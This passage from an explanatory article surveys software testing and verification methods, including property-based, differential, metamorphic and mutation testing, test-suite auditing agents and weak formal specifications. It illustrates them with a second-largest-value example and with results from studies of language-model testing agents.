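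AnyPoC rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex while also producing 37% more valid proofs for real bugs, so it was not simply rejecting more reports of every kind. The coding agents also had to produce runnable proofs, which suggests that AnyPoC's independent checks matter a great deal. Starting from more than 2,000 unreliable reports, AnyPoC helped find 121 new bugs. Developers have confirmed 108 of them, fixed 92, and added 46 of the proofs to their regular tests.

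A model may find a working counterexample without correctly explaining the bug. Three competitive programmers examined 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses for Deng and colleagues. Among programs that compiled, Arbiter's counterexample worked in 72% of the cases where its diagnosis was correct, but also in 10% of those where the diagnosis was wrong or empty. Anyone who uses the diagnosis to fix the program should therefore rerun the counterexample afterwards.

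However, Arbiter's diagnosis seems to have been more useful for repairing programs than the script that generates the counterexample. When GPT-OSS-120B revised programs for the hardest USACO problems, its programs scored an average of 39 out of 100 with the verdict and diagnosis, and 36 with the verdict and script.

Like a passing test, a failed search for a counterexample is evidence that a program is correct only to the extent that a faulty program would probably have given a different result. GPT-5.5 found counterexamples for 92% of the faulty programs on the harder USACO-Judge problems, so if it finds none for a program, an estimated 50% chance of a fault should fall to about 7%. The untrained Qwen model, without tools, found them for only 22%, so its failure should lower the estimate only to 44%.

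## Which testing methods reach cases the author did not consider?

Software testers have several methods for finding failures without thinking of every case in advance. Each replaces part of the author's frame but can leave other parts unchanged.

| Method | Source of the inputs | What the output is compared with | What can still come from the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | A generator | A general law | The law |
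| Differential testing | Usually a generator | Another program's output | A misunderstanding that both programs share |
| Metamorphic testing | Pairs of related inputs | The same program's output on the related input | The choice of relation |
| Mutation testing | A search for tests that notice inserted faults | The current program's output | The expected results |

### A general law and generated inputs

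In *property-based testing*, the tester writes down a law that the output must obey on every legal input, and a tool generates inputs in search of one that breaks it. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the law as

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here pre(x) means that x is a legal input, f(x) is the program's output, and P is the property that should hold. X is usually too large to test in full, so the tool samples from it. When it finds a failing input, it looks for a smaller one that also fails.

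A suitable law for the second-largest-value program is that the result is in the list and exactly one distinct value in the list is larger. On [5, 5, 3] the program returns 5, and no value is larger, so the test fails. The tester didn't have to suspect repeated values or work out that the answer is 3. The tool could shrink a long failing list to three numbers, such as [0, 1, 1], but no further, because a failure needs two copies of the largest value and one smaller value. The generator still has to produce only legal lists, and it has to draw values from a small range so that the largest often repeats.

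The method always replaces the author's inputs, but replaces the author's standard of correctness only if the law comes from another source. A tester who takes the law from the author's note, "the result is the next-to-last item of the sorted list", can generate a million lists without seeing a failure. A law can also be true but too weak. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function that loses some items but passes a test that only checks whether the output is in order.

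Writing good laws for programs to satisfy is hard for people. *Ranking Programs using Black Box Testing* (Claessen, Hughes and colleagues) reports a 2010 experiment in which 13 students wrote programs and tests. Seven used QuickCheck, a property-based testing tool, and six wrote ordinary tests with individual examples. On a task about sets of intervals, the researchers ran each student's tests on everyone's programs. Three QuickCheck users wrote tests that found bugs in 8, 10 and 11 programs, while the best set of ordinary tests found bugs in 8. Every ordinary set missed some edge case. But the other four QuickCheck users found no bugs, and three of them had submitted no tests. The groups are too small for firm conclusions.

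Language models can now do much of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads Python code, proposes laws the code should obey, tests them and reports the failures it classifies as real bugs. It produced 984 reports on 100 popular packages. The researchers had a model score the reports, drew 50 at random from the top 80%, and judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs. They would have reported 16 of the 50 to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports ranked highest by a later scoring scheme, 18 were valid. Each valid bug cost about $10 to find.

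The agent had instructions to test only properties with explicit support in the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. This should reduce false alarms, but the agent still judges the code by its author's standard. If the documentation misdescribes the task and the code follows the documentation, the agent will find no failure. For a public library this is often a reasonable compromise, because the documentation is the nearest thing to a specification.

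In at least one case the agent drew on outside knowledge. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues report in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that it tested whether a NumPy function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution ever returned negative ones, because that distribution has no negative values. The function sometimes did, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. The same approach produced a false alarm about a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent tested whether the date was always a Sunday, and for some years in the Julian calendar it was not. That function's maintainers replied that this was intended and came from differences between calendar systems.

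Naziri and colleagues gave the same agent a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and ten larger programs to test, including PyTorch, PostgreSQL and two compilers. They reported 180 bugs. Maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected three, but have not yet answered the other 68 reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. Of the 180 bugs, 156 were wrong results, which a test that checks only for crashes would have missed.

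The low number of rejections reflects heavy filtering. A second agent discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read every remaining candidate before reporting it. When they examined 30 unfiltered failures from a related experiment, nine were real (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 48%). A reviewer who runs such an agent without the filtering can expect most failures to be mistakes in the tests.

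Filtering can also lose real bugs. While testing a PyTorch function, the agent found and reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the input that caused it, so anyone who kept only the test would have missed the bug.

### A second program

*Differential testing* runs two implementations on the same input and compares their outputs. For the second-largest-value task, a reviewer could write a program that deletes every copy of the largest value and returns the largest number left. Given [5, 5, 3], the reviewer's program returns 3 and the author's returns 5. The difference doesn't show which program is wrong, but the reviewer now has to work out the correct answer for only that list.

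This replaces both the author's inputs and the author's expected results, but any mistake the two programs share goes undetected. For example, a second program that sorts the list in descending order and takes the second item looks different from the author's, but it also returns 5.

The other implementation can be part of the same system. In one of Naziri and colleagues' tests, the agent computed the nth value in a group of rows in PostgreSQL in two ways, with the function for that purpose and by listing all the values and picking the nth. For some groups with tied rows, the function returned nothing although the list contained a value. Another test compared text replacement in the database ArangoDB with Python's. When the original text was empty, ArangoDB returned null with a warning instead of an empty string. Its developers merged a fix the next day.

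### Two related inputs

In *metamorphic testing*, the tester runs a program on two related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. For example, adding another copy of the largest number to a list should not change its second-largest distinct value. The author's program returns 3 for [5, 3] and 5 for [5, 5, 3], so the tester can tell that at least one result is wrong without knowing the correct answer for either list.

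Most other relations would miss the fault. The program gives the same result when the tester shuffles the list, and its result correctly rises by 10 when the tester adds 10 to every number. The useful relation comes from the word "distinct" in the specification. A tester who overlooked that word, as the author did, has no reason to try the relation and might expect the answer to change. Passing a metamorphic test is also weak evidence that the results are right, because a program that always returned 0 would pass both the shuffling and extra-copy tests.

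The method suits databases, where it is hard to work out the right result of a complicated query. One established check divides a query's rows by whether a condition is true, false or unknown for each. Together, the three parts must contain the same rows as the original result. Zhong and Rigger (2026), in *Agentic Evolution of SQL Test Generators*, kept this check fixed and had coding agents extend the program that generates the queries. They did not let a model judge the results, because it might infer a wrong answer and report correct behaviour as a bug.

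The extended generators found 44 bugs in SQLite, DuckDB and PostgreSQL that developers have confirmed, and 34 of these have been fixed. One bug made SQLite return no rows for a query whose answer was -1. The existing check could have caught it earlier, but the old generator could not write that kind of query. In a fully automated run on DuckDB that cost $20.85, agents added 81 features to the generator and produced five bug reports that developers confirmed.

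Zhong and Rigger point out that a model choosing test cases directly may concentrate on familiar kinds of bug, such as mishandled boundary values, and leave unusual combinations of features untested. So a model can miss cases even when it ignores the author's examples. A generator that combines features at random can reach some cases that neither the author nor the model would think of.

### Faults inserted on purpose

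*Mutation testing* measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes mutants, which are copies of the program with small changes, and runs the tests on each. A test *kills* a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Surviving mutants point to behaviour that the tests do not check.

The author's two examples for the second-largest-value program kill the mutant `sorted(xs)[-1]`, which returns the largest value. They do not kill `sorted(xs)[1]`, which returns the second item in ascending order, because both examples are lists of three numbers, where the second item is also the next-to-last. This mutant's survival shows that the examples do not vary in length.

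Now suppose the tool happens to produce the correct program, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. This "mutant" also survives, and only a list whose largest value repeats, such as [5, 5, 3], can kill it. Mutation testing uses the current program's output as the expected result, so the test that kills the mutant has the wrong expected result, 5, and is fault-enforcing. A reviewer who works out the result for the same input from the specification will find the bug.

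Meta's mutation system, described in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025), has the same limit. A model inserts faults related to a chosen concern, such as privacy, and then writes tests that catch them. The prompt describes the original code as correct, and the system keeps only tests that pass on it. From 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's Android apps, the system made 9,095 faulty versions (mutants) and 571 tests. In trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. Selecting tests only for new line coverage would have discarded 277 of the 571, although each caught an inserted fault that no existing test caught.

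Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. Foster and colleagues had a model identify these *equivalent mutants*. On its own, the model found only 47% of them, and 79% of those it labelled equivalent really were. With simple preprocessing, perhaps to remove mutants whose code had not really changed, these figures rose to 96% and 95%.

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports tests that killed about 89% of the mutants (deliberately altered copies of a program) in each of two collections of Java programs. This score measures how well tests detect changes to a program, so it can be just as high when the original program is wrong.

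A newer system at Meta instead uses the previous version of the code as the standard. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, look for tests that pass on the code before a proposed change and fail after it. Suppose the old program was `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` and a developer removes `set` to simplify it. A test with input [5, 5, 3] and expected result 3 passes on the old version and fails on the new one. If the fault had been there from the start, both versions would return the same result and this method would miss it.

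Many such failures only reflect changes the developer intended. After automatic and human filtering, Becker and colleagues contacted 41 engineers about a change in behaviour. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. About 80% of the messages were false alarms, but engineers could dismiss each one within a few minutes because the researchers described the changed behaviour and asked whether it was intended, instead of asking them to read a test.

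### Agents that audit a test suite

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) best combines these methods. The study used 106 AtCoder problems and 20,375 submissions that had passed all the official tests. Five coding agents wrote up to 50 test inputs for each problem. They saw the problem statement and one accepted human solution, but not the official tests or the submissions being audited.

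Besides generating random inputs, one agent wrote deliberately wrong solutions for all 106 problems, according to labels that a model assigned to its sessions. This resembles mutation testing, which inserts faults into code. For 103 of the problems, the agent ran a wrong solution against the accepted one to find an input on which they differed.

A submission that gave an unexpected answer was not automatically counted as faulty. Each finding had to pass several checks:

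1. Eight accepted human solutions supplied the expected output by agreement. One of them was the solution the agents had seen.
2. Where the expected output was in dispute, the researchers used a larger group of accepted solutions or a *brute-force* program, which tries every possibility and is slow but easy to get right.
3. A validator confirmed that the input was legal. A model had written it from the problem statement alone, without seeing the inputs that broke the submissions.
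4. The researchers ran the submission again to confirm the failure, and removed differences that were only rounding errors.

OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, flagged 729 submissions that failed reproducibly. The researchers withdrew 125 because the expected output was wrong and 15 because of rounding. That left 589 faulty programs, or 2.9% of the sample, across 74 problems. Most gave wrong answers, and 44 crashed. One program that searched a text for repeated parts handled the first row of its table separately and did not record matches there, so it returned 0 instead of 1 for the two-letter text "aa".

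The withdrawn findings show that programs can agree and still be wrong. For one problem, 123 submissions disagreed with the eight reference solutions. The researchers checked against 200 accepted submissions and found that the eight were wrong. If they had trusted the eight, about one in six of Codex's findings would have been false.

Together, the five agents found 906 faulty programs. Codex missed 317 of these and found 130 that none of the other agents did. For another 1,094 programs, the agents found only failures on illegal inputs, so the researchers excluded them. Without the legality check, the count would have included more unproven faults than proven ones. Some of the excluded programs may also fail on legal inputs, but the researchers did not look for legal replacements for those inputs, so 906 is a minimum.

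The legality check depends on the validators, so each had to accept every official input for its problem and reject an empty one. The researchers then tried 416 deliberately illegal inputs, such as a "tree" that contained a loop, on a sample of the validators, which rejected them all. A validator that is too strict would hide some real faults but could not cause a correct solution to be reported as faulty. A model also wrote new solutions without access to the expected outputs, and these solutions agreed with the expected outputs in every one of Codex's wrong-answer cases. One of the researchers examined 203 of the 906 findings and overturned none.

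The official tests are still needed alongside the agents' tests. Of 26,682 submissions with known faults, the official tests caught 93.6%, the five agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random inputs caught 82.7%. Codex's tests missed 1,136 faulty submissions that the official tests caught.

Xie and colleagues also used 41 new Codeforces problems for which no official tests were available. They collected 63 faulty programs written by language models that passed the sample tests. An agent's 50 inputs caught 95% of them on average, compared with 81% for the best older method and 45% for random inputs. The 63 include only programs that at least one method exposed as faulty, so the true rates are probably lower.

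These problems show the risk of using models to check one another. In 15 tests, the most common answer among the model-written solutions differed from the one the human reference solutions gave. The researchers accepted the human answer in all 15. They confirmed 13 by brute force and judged the other two from the pattern of agreement, because those inputs were too large for that.

Variety seems to explain much of the agents' advantage over random testing. Many random inputs repeat much the same test, while each input in a good set breaks a different assumption. In a separate experiment on 24 problems with up to 20 inputs each, the first random input caught about 65% as many faulty programs as the full random set, while an agent's first input caught only 32% as many as its full set. From the sixth input on, each new agent input caught another 2.6% of the faulty programs on average, compared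 with 0.4% for random inputs.

### What does a reviewer gain by reading the code first?

The auditing agents wrote one set of tests per problem, and the researchers ran it on an average of 192 accepted programs. Codex typically took 13 minutes per problem, and testing more programs would have required no more work from it. Attacking each program individually, as Xu and colleagues did, takes far more work because the process starts again with every submission.

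Writing tests without seeing the code also keeps the code from influencing the expected results, which helps explain why hiding the code raised detection from 14% to 25% in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues.

A reviewer who tests without reading the code cannot choose inputs that target its particular faults. Anyone who reads `sorted(xs)[-2]` carefully can see that it does not remove duplicates and immediately test a list with a repeated maximum. Some faults are almost impossible to find without reading the code. Suppose a program uses 999,983 internally to mean "no value yet", although the specification allows that number in the list. A reader may notice this at once, but a tester who has not seen the code has no reason to try that number.

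Becker and colleagues' results suggest that what the reader looks for also matters. They measured the share of changes for which each method produced at least one test that passed before the change and failed after it. The share was 3.6% for tests written without seeing the change, and 4.0% when a model saw the change and simply treated it as a fault to detect. It rose to 7.9% when the model first inferred what the developer was trying to do and listed ways the attempt might go wrong, although this method produced fewer tests per change. Not all of these failures are bugs, and the methods covered somewhat different sets of changes. Still, thinking about the purpose of a change seems to have helped more than seeing its text.

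A reviewer can get some of both advantages by listing cases and their expected answers from the specification before reading the code. The reviewer can then add any inputs that come to mind while reading the code, as long as their expected answers still come from the specification.

### When the specification is too narrow

All of this assumes that the specification is right, and *formal verification* relies on that assumption even more heavily. A computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a formal specification, which consists of a *precondition* that defines the legal inputs and a *postcondition* that states what must be true of the output. A valid proof covers every legal input, so nobody has to think of a particular input such as [5, 5, 3]. But it shows only that the program meets the specification somebody wrote.

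Either the precondition or the postcondition can hide the fault in the second-largest-value program. If the precondition requires all the values to be different, the program is provably correct, but for an easier task. The program is also provably correct for every list in the original task if the postcondition requires only that the result is in the list and that some other position holds a value at least as large. For [5, 5, 3], the program returns 5, which meets this postcondition because the other 5 is at least as large.

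*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification *sound* if every correct program satisfies it, and *complete* if every program that satisfies it is correct. The weak postcondition above is sound but incomplete. Proving that a known correct program meets a specification is evidence that the specification is sound, but not that it is complete.

The benchmark contains 1,006 contest problems with specifications, programs and proofs. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 for both if it is missing. Part of its specification requires the result to have length two. That condition alone would let a program that always returned [0, 0] pass verification. The real specification had many more conditions, but its first version still accepted [-9, -8] because it didn't require each position to be -1 or non-negative.

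The researchers found this gap by testing the specification on wrong answers. They paired legal inputs with incorrect outputs, many of them from mutants of the correct program, and checked whether the postcondition rejected each pair. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, about 6% of the benchmark, even though people had already reviewed the material. The same test works on the weak postcondition for the second-largest value. Pairing [5, 5, 3] with the wrong answer 5 reveals the gap, but someone still has to think of that pair or generate it.

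Models are much worse at writing specifications than at writing code. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57%. It wrote a specification, a program and a proof that worked together for 6.8%. If the same model writes all three, a successful proof may therefore show only that the program meets a specification that leaves out part of the task.

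Specifications by human experts can be wrong too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems in the proof language Lean. A model must first write a specification and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference, then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

Three coding agents attempted these tasks and reported any that they thought a benchmark error made impossible. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications for 80 of the 161 problems, and CLEVER's authors accepted all of these findings. For 13 other problems, the description allowed a reasonable interpretation that differed from the reference.

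The reference specifications tended to require too little, for example by leaving the result open for unusual inputs. A wrong program can then be proved to meet the specification. Errors in the references also made good specifications look bad. In its first run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that it judged valid for 147 problems, but could prove only 59 of them equivalent to the reference.

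A proof of equivalence can succeed even when both specifications are useless. If no program could satisfy either one, the two are logically equivalent, so CLEVER's test accepts them. An earlier study that used property-based testing on the same benchmark flagged only 18 specifications, 16 of them for requiring too little. The agents probably found many more errors because they had to prove that two independently written specifications agreed, and a failed proof often led them to the exact input on which the two differed.
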